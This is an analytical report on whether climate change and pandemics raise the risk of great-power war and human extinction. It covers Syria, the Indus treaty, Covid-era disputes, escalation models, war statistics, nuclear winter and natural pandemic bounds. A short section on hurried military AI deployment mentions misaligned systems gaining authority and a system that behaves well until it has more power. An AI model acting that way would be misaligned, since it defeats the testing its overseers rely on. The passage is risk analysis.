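The interval also leaves out the largest source of doubt, which is whether the drying trend is real. If Selby and colleagues are right that it isn't, D′ has no basis and the estimate could be zero. Someone who thinks each side is equally likely to be right should lower the estimate from 3.8% to 1.9%, or to about 1% with the smaller β. Selby and colleagues' criticism of the migration figures matters less here, because β measures the total effect of drought through any route. But β is an average over many places, and the effect in Syria might be several times larger, or negative.

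Heat, however, could raise the estimate. Those years in Syria were unusually hot as well as dry, but Hsiang and Burke left out the heat because Kelley and colleagues had not worked out how much of it was due to climate change. If climate change made those years hotter by 1σ, the extra heat would have added about 11% to Syria's risk on the 2015 estimate for heat, or around 5% on the newer one.

None of these figures suggests that climate change was the main cause of the war. The war did not lead to fighting between great powers, though it came closer than most civil wars do. Russia began air strikes in September 2015, when an American-led coalition was already bombing the Islamic State in Syria, and the two militaries set up a telephone line to keep their aircraft apart. In February 2018 American forces killed a large number of pro-government fighters near Deir ez-Zor, including Russian mercenaries,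 but neither government treated the incident as a reason for war. If climate change added a few per cent to the chance of the civil war, it added at most a similar percentage to the chance of such encounters in Syria, unless it also made foreign intervention more likely.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus case starts much closer to a possible nuclear war, because India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. They signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960 after the World Bank mediated. India can use the three eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) freely, while the western rivers (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab) go mainly to Pakistan, which depends on them for most of its farming (Arab News, *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’*, 2026). Pakistan's share is about 80% of the basin's water, according to The Tribune's *India's national interests at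 heart of Indus Treaty debate, says analyst*.

The Indus Waters Treaty allows India, which lies upstream on the western rivers, to build hydroelectric plants there only if they store little water. Most disputes under the treaty are about how much storage is allowed. Pakistan objects to two Indian projects, Kishenganga and Ratle, because a larger reservoir would give India more control over when the water arrives. A farmer can lose a crop if the water comes three weeks late, even if the total for the year doesn't change.

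The Indus Waters Treaty survived the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the Kargil conflict of 1999. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India placed the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism" (quoted in *The river in between*, Khan 2026). On 7 May India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over four days the two countries exchanged drone, missile and artillery attacks, and each struck the other's air bases. Several dozen people died before a ceasefire on 10 May.

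The ceasefire did not restore the treaty. India's foreign ministry again tied the suspension to terrorism in June 2026 (IANS, *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism*, 2026), and Indian diplomats did the same at the United Nations in July (IANS, *Indus Treaty to remain in abeyance until cross-border terror ends*, 2026). On 31 August an arbitration court in The Hague ruled that the treaty remains in force and that India cannot suspend it alone. India does not recognise the court. It argues that a neutral expert was already considering the same dispute when the court took it up, and that the treaty does not allow both proceedings at once.

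India is going ahead with projects that Pakistan considers a threat, including a tunnel to carry water from the Chenab to the Beas and a plan to flush silt from the Salal reservoir. Pakistani officials have reported unusual changes in river flow. In April 2025 Pakistan's government warned that it would treat any attempt to block or divert its share of the water as an act of war, and the chairman of its senate repeated the warning in 2026.

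### Did climate change cause the Indus crisis?

The order of events gives little support to a climate explanation. The suspension came one day after a terrorist attack, and the missile strikes came two weeks later. No drought or flood set off either event, and neither government claimed that one had. India's condition for restoring the treaty concerns terrorism rather than water.

Before the attack, however, India had formally asked to renegotiate the treaty in January 2023 and again in August 2024, citing population growth, its need for clean energy, and terrorism. The Tribune describes a policy paper that also lists climate change among India's concerns. Hydroelectric power is one way to reduce emissions, so part of the pressure on the treaty comes from efforts to limit climate change. These concerns may explain why suspending the treaty appealed to India after the attack, but they do not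 explain why India wanted to punish Pakistan that week.

Climate change may matter more for what happens next. Melting glaciers and a less predictable monsoon make the timing of river flows more important to Pakistan and harder to predict. If the Chenab runs low in a planting season, Pakistan may not be able to tell whether the cause is the weather or an Indian reservoir. This is the problem of private information from bargaining theory, since India knows how much water it has held back but Pakistan has little reason to believe India's account. The treaty reduced this problem by requiring both sides to exchange river data through a joint commission. In August 2025 India warned Pakistan of floods, but through diplomats instead of the commission.

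New dams could also create a commitment problem. India has too little storage on the western rivers to cut off Pakistan's water for long. If India were about to finish dams that would let it do so, Pakistan might prefer to attack them before they were ready. Because both states have nuclear weapons, an attack would make sense under Powell's condition only if the dams greatly shifted the balance of power. India could also agree to limit the dams or accept inspections. The commitment problem makes further threats likely, but war over the river would probably require several failures at once.

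The Indus case suggests that climate change has raised the stakes of a dispute that had other causes. The political crisis came first and removed an institution that had helped the two countries manage scarcity, whereas in the usual threat multiplier argument, scarcity first weakens a state and unrest follows. Earlier research found that strong river treaties offset the effect of water shortages on the risk of military conflict. If that holds for the Indus, an equally dry year is more dangerous now than in 2024.

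### Covid-19, blame and trade

Covid-19 tested relations between major powers more directly than the Syrian drought or the Indus dispute, because it began in China and spread to every other major power. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. President Donald Trump, then in his first term, called it the "Chinese virus".

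Blame for the pandemic had its clearest consequences in Australia. On 19 April 2020 its foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry into the origin and early handling of the outbreak. A week later China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed tariffs of about 80% on barley. Over the next year it also restricted imports of Australian coal, wine, timber and lobster.

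The timing suggests that the call for an inquiry contributed to these measures, but China and Australia were already in dispute before the pandemic. In 2018, China began its investigation of Australian barley, and Australia passed laws against foreign interference and banned the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. The call for an inquiry was only one of 14 grievances on a list that the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists in November 2020.

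In May 2020 more than 130 other countries sponsored a resolution at the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, calling for an impartial evaluation of the international response. China supported the resolution and did not punish most of its sponsors. Australia had spoken first and more bluntly, but its relations with Beijing were also already poor. China had used trade restrictions in political disputes before the pandemic. It restricted Norwegian salmon after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize went to a Chinese dissident, and South Korean businesses after Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system.

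Both governments limited the damage to their own economies. China kept buying Australian iron ore, which its steel mills could not easily replace, and Australian farmers found other buyers for much of their barley. China lifted the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine tariffs in 2024, after a change of government in Canberra. This fits the expectation that a trade dispute between states with a lot to lose can last for years without approaching war.

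The effect on public opinion and alliances may last longer. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Australians with an unfavourable view of China rose from 57% in 2019 to 81% in 2020. In September 2021 Australia announced the AUKUS pact, under which the United States and Britain will help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. China's military expansion is enough to explain the pact. The dispute over trade in goods such as barley probably made it easier to win voters' support, but is unlikely to have caused a defence commitment lasting decades.

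The dispute over the origin of the virus continues. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the data it requested. Earlier that year the CIA had judged, with low confidence, that an accident was more likely, while a Chinese government paper suggested that the virus might have come from the United States. After years of such claims, neither government could easily accept the other's version without embarrassment at home.

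### Masks and vaccines

Shortages caused disputes even between allies. In March 2020 Germany banned exports of masks while Italy, its ally, was pleading for them. By late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports, mostly of medical supplies, because of the pandemic. In January 2021 the European Union introduced controls on vaccine exports and announced that it would override part of its agreement on Northern Ireland to stop doses from reaching Britain by that route. It withdrew the announcement within hours. Italy later blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia.

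Poorer countries suffered more from the vaccine shortage. India, a major supplier to the international vaccine scheme Covax, stopped most exports in spring 2021 during a severe wave of Covid-19 at home, and did not resume deliveries to Covax until November. Covax delivered fewer than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned for that year. Many governments resented this, but none went to war over it, as bargaining theory would predict. The shortage passed as manufacturers made more doses.

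Rivalry between countries did distort the supply of aid. China and Russia sent vaccines to countries whose support they wanted. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines, where many people were still waiting for any vaccine. According to Reuters, the campaign was partly a response to Chinese claims that the United States had caused the pandemic.

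### Did the pandemic worsen relations between great powers?

Relations between the United States and China deteriorated quickly in 2020. The two countries expelled each other's journalists, and in July each closed one of the other's consulates. But they had been fighting a trade war since 2018, and the United States accused staff at the Chinese consulate in Houston of spying when it closed it. According to Pew, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 47% in 2018 to 60% in 2019, before the pandemic, and reached 73% in 2020. The pandemic may have sped up the decline, but the 2020 figure would have been about the same if the earlier trend had continued.

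In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. It was the deadliest clash between major powers that year. China had largely controlled its Covid-19 outbreak by then, while India had not, so some observers suspected that Beijing was exploiting a weakened rival. No public record of Chinese decision-making confirms this. The two countries had disputed the border for decades and were both building roads near it, which would explain the clash without a pandemic. They also kept to an agreement not to use firearms there, so the deaths did not lead to a wider war.

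Governments mostly treated the pandemic as part of disputes they already had. Countries on good terms, such as Germany and Italy, had bitter but short disputes over supplies, while those on bad terms found new accusations to make and fewer reasons to compromise. China and Australia are the strongest example of the pandemic worsening a relationship, and even they did not threaten force. A more lethal disease could cause greater anger, but it would also give governments more urgent things to do.

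### What became of cooperation

The pandemic did lead to a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 after 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained. In a future pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and medicines available to the WHO, at least half of that as donations. But the negotiators had not agreed on how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens in return, so they left this to an annex that had to be finished before any country could sign. The agreement will then take effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

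The United States took no part in the vote. Trump had begun to withdraw the country from the WHO in July 2020, accusing the organisation of deferring to China, but Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump restarted it in January 2025, citing the WHO's mishandling of Covid-19, and it took effect a year later. China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, which may increase its influence there.

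The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox despite their rivalry, so rivalry alone does not explain why cooperation failed during Covid-19. Smallpox was an old disease that neither side blamed on the other, whereas any inquiry into the Covid-19 outbreak also meant examining the actions of China, one of the great powers.

The US withdrawal from the WHO is the clearest lasting damage that a government has justified by citing the pandemic, and it has little to do with war. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and its laboratories had helped track influenza and other diseases. If losing that cooperation delays the detection of a future outbreak, Covid-19 will have raised the risk from later pandemics, whether or not it made any war more likely.

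## War records and models of escalation to great-power war and extinction

Uppsala University's UCDP, which counts conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year, reported in June 2026 that there were 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were interstate conflicts, also a record, up from two in 2023. They included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel, as well as shorter fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Syria. None of the eight had great powers on both sides.

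Thirteen of the 65 conflicts killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Uppsala University put all deaths from organised violence that year at about 244,600, while Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, gives more than 255,000 using data from the same Uppsala programme. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62% of all battle deaths. The number of conflicts is a poor guide to how many people died, because four days of fighting between India and Pakistan count the same as a year of war in Ukraine.

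### Why the rise is not evidence about climate or Covid-19

The number of interstate conflicts quadrupled in two years, far more than any measured effect of weather could explain. Recent studies find about 5% more group conflict for each standard deviation rise in temperature. Even if this applied to wars between states, and the whole world had been three standard deviations hotter than usual, the number of conflicts would have risen only from two to 2.3.

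The timing of Covid-19 does not fit the rise in interstate conflicts well, since the WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023 and that year had only two such conflicts. A delayed effect is possible, but nobody has shown one, and several of the new conflicts had obvious causes. India struck Pakistan after a terrorist attack, and Israel attacked Iran over its nuclear programme and moved into Syria after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. Rustad notes that several dormant border disputes turned violent and links this to growing global tension. Climate change or the pandemic may have added a little to that tension, but a worldwide count of conflicts cannot separate their effect from that of everything else that changed.

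The count matters here for another reason. Each of these conflicts is a possible starting point for a larger war.

### A model of direct escalation

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether researchers have paid too little attention to smaller wars as a source of catastrophic risk. By smaller wars they mean everything except war between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's invasion of a weaker neighbour. Their first model follows a single conflict as it grows:

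great-power wars per year = N × I × E × (1 − D)

N is the number of new smaller conflicts each year. I is the share in which great powers become involved on opposite sides, and E is the share of those in which their involvement creates serious pressure to escalate. D is the share of these dangerous situations that the powers manage to defuse. (Kempkey and colleagues write the result as a probability. Because N is a yearly rate, it is strictly an expected number of wars, but the two are almost equal when the risk is small.)

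As an illustration, with inputs that do not come from the paper, suppose five smaller conflicts begin each year, great powers take opposite sides in 10% of them, 10% of those become dangerous, and the powers defuse 98% of the dangerous ones. This gives 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001 great-power wars a year, or a 9.5% chance of at least one in a century.

- If climate shocks add 5% to the number of smaller conflicts, the chance per century rises to 10%.
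- If the powers defuse only 96% of dangerous situations instead of 98%, it rises to 18%.

A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the failure rate, from 2% to 4%. A pandemic that left two governments unwilling to talk to each other could therefore matter more than one that started several new rebellions.

The example probably exaggerates the effect of climate, because it treats all smaller conflicts as equally likely to draw in great powers. Kempkey and colleagues cite research in which about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflict. They name three present-day cases:

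- In the South China Sea, Chinese ships confront Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, and the United States has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines.
- India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons, the United States and China, which Kempkey and colleagues say is new.
- In Sudan's civil war at least six foreign states support the two sides, and a planned Russian base at Port Sudan would bring Russian and American warships close together.

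Extra rebellions in places that no great power cares about would raise N but barely change the result. A drought on the Indus would change the result more, because it would affect India and Pakistan, which great powers already back.

### A model of indirect deterioration

Smaller wars may also damage relations between great powers without growing into great-power wars themselves. The second model is:

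great-power wars per year = M × C × W

C is the yearly number of crises between great powers, W is the share of crises that become wars, and M is a multiplier for the effect of smaller conflicts, which make no difference if M is 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crisis occurs every five years and 1% of crises lead to war. The chance of war over a century is then 18%. If smaller conflicts raise M to 1.1, that chance rises to almost 20%.

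Kempkey and colleagues describe several ways in which M could rise. Weak states can change patrons, as military governments in the Sahel did when they expelled French troops and turned to Russian paramilitaries, and rivals may test the new patron's commitments. Wars also let armies test new weapons. Ukraine's Avengers system uses machine vision to flag about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and other armies are spending more on similar technology. If leaders come to believe that such weapons favour whoever attacks first, a crisis becomes more dangerous. So far, though, cheap drones in Ukraine have arguably favoured the defender, which should make a crisis less dangerous.

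Kempkey and colleagues conclude that smaller wars probably raise the chance of great-power war, and will raise it more as AI improves. Autonomous weapons might attack a great power's forces by mistake, and faster decisions leave diplomats less time. The researchers use ratings such as "likely" and "somewhat likely" to express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, which may be small. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war from all causes, so they cannot say what share of it smaller wars contribute. They also assess the pathways separately, although some share causes and may reinforce each other, or may overlap so that the same danger is counted twice. The models are most useful for showing which numbers someone would need to know.

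### The case that deterrence and crisis management would hold

None of the dozens of proxy wars of the Cold War led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The closest case was Korea, where American and Chinese armies fought each other and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. Even there the fighting stayed within limits and ended in an armistice. (China did not yet have nuclear weapons. Someone who counts it as a great power in 1950 should count Korea as a great-power war, and start the long peace in 1953.)

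Kempkey and colleagues think this record reflects good management of a high risk. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. A great power's commitment to defend an ally failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41% of 58 cases. Kempkey and colleagues credit the record to direct communication, hours to decide, loose control between patrons and proxies, and a shared understanding of what might provoke a nuclear response. They doubt that all of these will survive faster, AI-enabled warfare.

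The same facts can support a more optimistic reading. If staff correctly dismissed all 1,152 alarms, the procedures for checking them may have been very good. Proxies can also prevent escalation, because a patron that can deny involvement can back down. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more serious only after it invaded openly in 2022. So greater involvement by great powers does not always raise the chance of escalation, although a model that multiplies the two can easily give that impression.

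In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, four researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, consider six ways AI could lead to a major war and judge each unlikely to start one directly. AI could shift the balance of power, tempt a state to attack before a rival pulls ahead, make aggression easier, cause unrest at home, act by accident, or give leaders bad advice. They argue that leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. The first two reasons apply equally to a crisis that begins with a drought or an epidemic.

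Bargaining theory supports this view, since the more destruction leaders expect, the wider the range of settlements they should prefer to war. Recent crises also fit it. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days in 2025, and Russia and the United States kept a telephone line open during the war in Syria. But such successes cannot show that the risk of escalation is very low. If there had been 50 proxy wars, each with the same independent chance of escalating, and none had escalated, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance per war of one in 10,000 or of nearly 6%.

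### How small wars become large

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) investigated whether large wars start large, last a long time or grow more intense. They calculated an escalation factor for each year of a war by dividing the next year's battle deaths by that year's. If a war kills 2,000 people in one year and 6,000 in the next, the escalation factor is 3. Their data cover 1946 to 2008.

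Clauset and colleagues found that escalation is the main reason some wars become very large. Each further year of fighting has about a 10% chance of at least roughly doubling the yearly death toll, and a 1% chance of increasing it tenfold or more. Falls of the same size are about equally common. This fits poorly with the idea that fighting ends wars by revealing which side is stronger, because fighting should then tend to subside as both sides learn. They suggest that commitment problems may play a larger part.

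Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to become less intense the following year, but wars between states show no such tendency. Governments can tax and conscript on a scale that rebels cannot, and allies can join them. The difference weakens the case that climate change indirectly threatens extinction, because almost all of the statistical evidence on climate concerns conflict within states, which is more likely to lose intensity after escalating. Foreign support may allow civil wars to keep escalating. Clauset and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why the Greek civil war of 1946–49 killed 154,000 people in battle in a country of 7.4 million.

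The contrast between civil and interstate wars is less certain than it looks. Clauset and colleagues had 1,415 year-to-year changes from 188 civil wars, but only 97 from 18 interstate wars, so they could have missed a tendency for interstate wars to subside. They also had to adapt their civil-war model to reproduce the sizes of interstate wars. The best-fitting version had 20 times more first-year deaths and twice as frequent escalation. This shows that escalation can produce wars as large as past interstate wars, but other adjustments also fitted.

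### The chance of a very large war

Records of past wars also give a rough estimate of how often very large ones occur. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Their sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are much more common than under a bell curve. If people's heights followed a power law with today's average, most Americans would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

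For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the share that reach x deaths or more is:

share = (x / 7,061)^−0.53

Each tenfold increase in size makes a war only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million in the dataset). One of the 95 wars was that large, and a new war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 times a century. If each war has a 1 in 95 chance of being that large, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42%, close to Clauset's 43%. His estimate therefore depends heavily on that one war. The formula gives a somewhat lower chance, a little over a third.

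The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a broadly similar result in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he put the chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population, or at least 70 million people, at about 13% in a century with 50 wars. Clauset's formula gives about 19% for a war of that size. Braumoeller also found that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to its combatants as the First World War. He thinks the largest wars need no special cause, because they result from leaders repeatedly deciding to keep fighting.

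These statistics are almost no help in estimating the risk of extinction. Extending Clauset's formula to 8 billion battle deaths gives a chance of 1.7% per century, but this result is meaningless because such a war would be nearly 500 times the size of the largest in the data, and armies would run out of soldiers long before everyone was dead. The data also cover about 120 years before nuclear weapons existed and fewer than 60 years since. Nuclear weapons may have made great-power wars rarer and far deadlier, in which case the old relationship between frequency and size no longer holds.

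### Why a long peace is weak evidence

The absence since 1945 of any war on the scale of the Second World War could be due to chance, though many people take it as a sign that the risk has fallen. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changes, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003, when there were only five large wars. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of the record. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another century after 2003 before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

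A simpler calculation for great-power war alone gives much the same answer. Suppose the risk is 2% a year, or two wars a century on average. The chance of no such war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 is then 0.98^80, or 20%. If the risk had fallen to 0.5% a year, the chance would be 67%. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 1946 should now be 77% confident in the lower one. The peace is therefore some evidence that the risk fell, but it is weak evidence of how far. At 0.1% a year, the chance of 80 peaceful years is 92%, only about 1.4 times the chance at 0.5%, although a fivefold difference in the rate would greatly change an estimate of extinction risk.

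Other researchers think the decline is real. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object to the Correlates of War dataset, which Clauset and Braumoeller both used. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, it includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised. It therefore records no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the past look more peaceful than it was. Using a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they find that wars began much less often after 1950. They argue that both sides learned from the Korean War that trying to overturn the status quo by force was very dangerous.

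Part of the disagreement is about how to measure war. The evidence for a decline is stronger when researchers divide deaths by world population, which has grown enormously. Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes a larger population in Canada would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. But Spagat and colleagues find a decline in the number of relatively large wars without it, and their criticism of the older data is convincing. If wars now begin half as often, Clauset's 43% falls to about 25%, which is a real improvement but still a substantial risk. Spagat and colleagues' data end in 2011, before the recent rise in interstate conflict.

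### From nuclear war to famine

Even a war with hundreds of millions of deaths would leave most people alive. The main reason to think that a nuclear war could threaten people everywhere is nuclear winter. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, sets out the sequence:

1. Heat and blast from nuclear explosions start fires across cities.
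2. Where there is enough fuel and the weather allows it, the fires merge into firestorms, which send soot upwards in columns of hot air.
3. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
4. The soot blocks sunlight. Land cools, rainfall patterns change, and damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet radiation.
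5. Crops, livestock and fisheries produce less, including in countries that took no part in the war.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine. They combined models of climate, crops and fisheries for wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They found that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the largest case, average food production fell by about 90% within a few years. They assumed that international trade in food would stop.

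These figures depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) explains that researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot there would cause severe cooling, but disagree about whether that much would reach it. University scientists mostly think it could, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, mostly doubt it. Ross attributes the doubts partly to institutional interests, since the prospect of nuclear winter makes a first strike look suicidal. Those interests are a reason to examine the laboratories' work closely, but they do not settle how high the smoke would rise.

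The National Academies committee did no modelling and took neither side. It found that the fires and the social consequences were among the least certain steps, and that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Nobody knows well how much material in modern cities would burn, how rubble burns, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. The committee also thought that some older studies assumed too many weapons. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the roughly 4,400 in Xia and colleagues' largest. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

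### Why many analysts still expect survivors

In Xia and colleagues' worst case, 5.3 billion people out of about 6.7 billion would starve. This would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not extinction, because more than a billion people would remain. Australia and New Zealand would keep more of their harvests than most countries, because oceans cool more slowly than land and most of the smoke would begin in the northern hemisphere. People could also eat stored grain, slaughter livestock, or grow crops that tolerate cold. To cause extinction, famine would have to kill everyone, including people in the countries with the best remaining harvests. If only one in 100,000 of today's roughly 8 billion people survived, about 80,000 would remain.

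There are reasons to be less confident that humanity would survive a nuclear war. The National Academies review excluded radioactive fallout, and famine models leave out much of the disease, ultraviolet damage and further fighting that might follow. The review also mentions that cooling could set off long-lasting ice-age conditions, because ice and snow reflect sunlight. A small, scattered population could also die out later, after a second disaster. These possibilities are hard to quantify, but to cause extinction, each would have to affect even the best-protected places.

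Humanity might survive a nuclear war but never recover. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reports Ord's estimate that nuclear war has about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model.

### Secret weapons programmes

War, or even the fear of it, could also raise the risk of extinction by encouraging states to develop something more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, but within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which used civilian research as cover for a huge biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed tens of thousands of people and that Soviet officials never believed the Americans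 had given up their own biological weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons programme worked on diseases including smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the accident could not have started a pandemic, but a smallpox accident might have. The Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox during the same years, which is strong evidence that cooperation on health does not necessarily build trust about weapons.

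This route to extinction does not require a great-power war, since the Soviet programme grew during a long period without one. Hostility does not make such a programme inevitable either. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, during the Vietnam War, partly because nuclear weapons already provided deterrence. Most governments have little use for a disease that would kill their own people. The danger is that a programme meant to produce usable weapons might create a pathogen that can spread everywhere, and then lose control of it. Climate change or a natural pandemic would add to this danger only if it made governments more afraid of each other or made secret research easier to justify.

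### Hurried deployment of AI

Military rivalry might also lead governments to deploy AI systems before anyone knows whether they are safe. If misaligned AI could kill everyone, shorter testing raises the risk of extinction. McAleese argues that worsening relations between major powers, even without war, would make it harder to agree on limits and increase technological competition. He adds that climate change might contribute by increasing tension over resources such as water or by making desperate governments more willing to take risks with new technology.

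Kempkey and colleagues describe how this could happen even in smaller wars. A losing army may use an AI system without waiting months for careful testing. A government short of officials and officers may let AI take over intelligence or planning, which would give a misaligned system more information and authority. The confusion of war would make its failures harder to notice and correct. Kempkey and colleagues regard this as the most speculative part of their paper and give no numbers for it. All of this requires the warring countries to have access to AI systems capable enough to be dangerous.

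Armies also have a reason to test AI systems for visible failures, because commanders want weapons that behave predictably and obey orders. Such tests help less against a system that behaves well until it has more power. A great-power war could slow AI development, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips and a war there would probably interrupt production for years. A long crisis without fighting might make AI more dangerous than a war would, because developers would still get chips and would have more reason to hurry.

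## Natural and engineered pandemics as extinction threats

No pandemic on record has come close to killing everyone. The Black Death killed one in three Europeans in the 14th century, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024), and perhaps one in ten people worldwide. Ord puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 3–6% of the world's population, but some estimates are nearer 1%. For COVID-19, the WHO estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. The worst losses were probably in the Americas, where the Indigenous population may have fallen by as much as 90% after Europeans arrived. Some people survived there even though many diseases struck in succession, alongside war, enslavement and hunger.

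According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to stay alive or reproduce. A disease that killed 99.9% of today's 8 billion people would leave 8 million, which is probably more than were alive when farming began.

### What the survival of the species shows

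Humans have always lived with infectious disease, and the fact that they are still here limits how dangerous natural disease can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this into a calculation. If natural causes have the same small chance μ of ending the species every year, the probability of surviving for t years is:

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

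*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate μ were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the probability would be e^(−2.3), or one in ten, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have only modest confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers this bound tenfold, to 1 in 870,000.

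Over a century, the three bounds come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They cover all natural causes, including asteroids and volcanoes, so the risk from disease alone must be smaller. They are upper limits rather than estimates, because a rate of almost zero would fit the record even better.

Survivorship bias changes these bounds by less than a factor of two in the simplest model used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The bias arises because only a species that has survived can calculate its extinction rate, so humanity's long record might reflect luck. They reply that a lucky species would usually still have a short record. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, the few species that learned to date fossils would mostly have done so in about that time. The bias becomes severe only if a species almost never develops science in much less than 200,000 years, which they find implausible.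 Other human species typically lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, which also fits the bounds.

The calculation assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. Modern travel may have raised it, since a disease that would once have wiped out one isolated group can now reach every continent within days. But if natural disease had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound. Human activity would then account for nearly all of the risk. The bounds do not apply to engineered pathogens, because no earlier generation faced them.

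### Why natural diseases leave survivors

The usual explanation is that a disease which kills quickly has little time to spread. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to one new person every two days. If people stay infectious for ten days, each infects five others and the outbreak grows. If the disease kills them after one day, each infects only half a person on average and the outbreak dies out.

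Even a disease that spreads well misses some people, because those who have recovered or died no longer pass it on. In the standard model of an epidemic, the share s who are never infected satisfies:

s = e^(−R(1 − s))

R is the number of people each case infects at the start of an epidemic, and s is the share of people who are never infected. When R is 5, s is about 0.7%, or 56 million people worldwide, even if everyone mixes freely and takes no precautions. In a real epidemic, people stay at home when their neighbours start dying, so more would escape infection.

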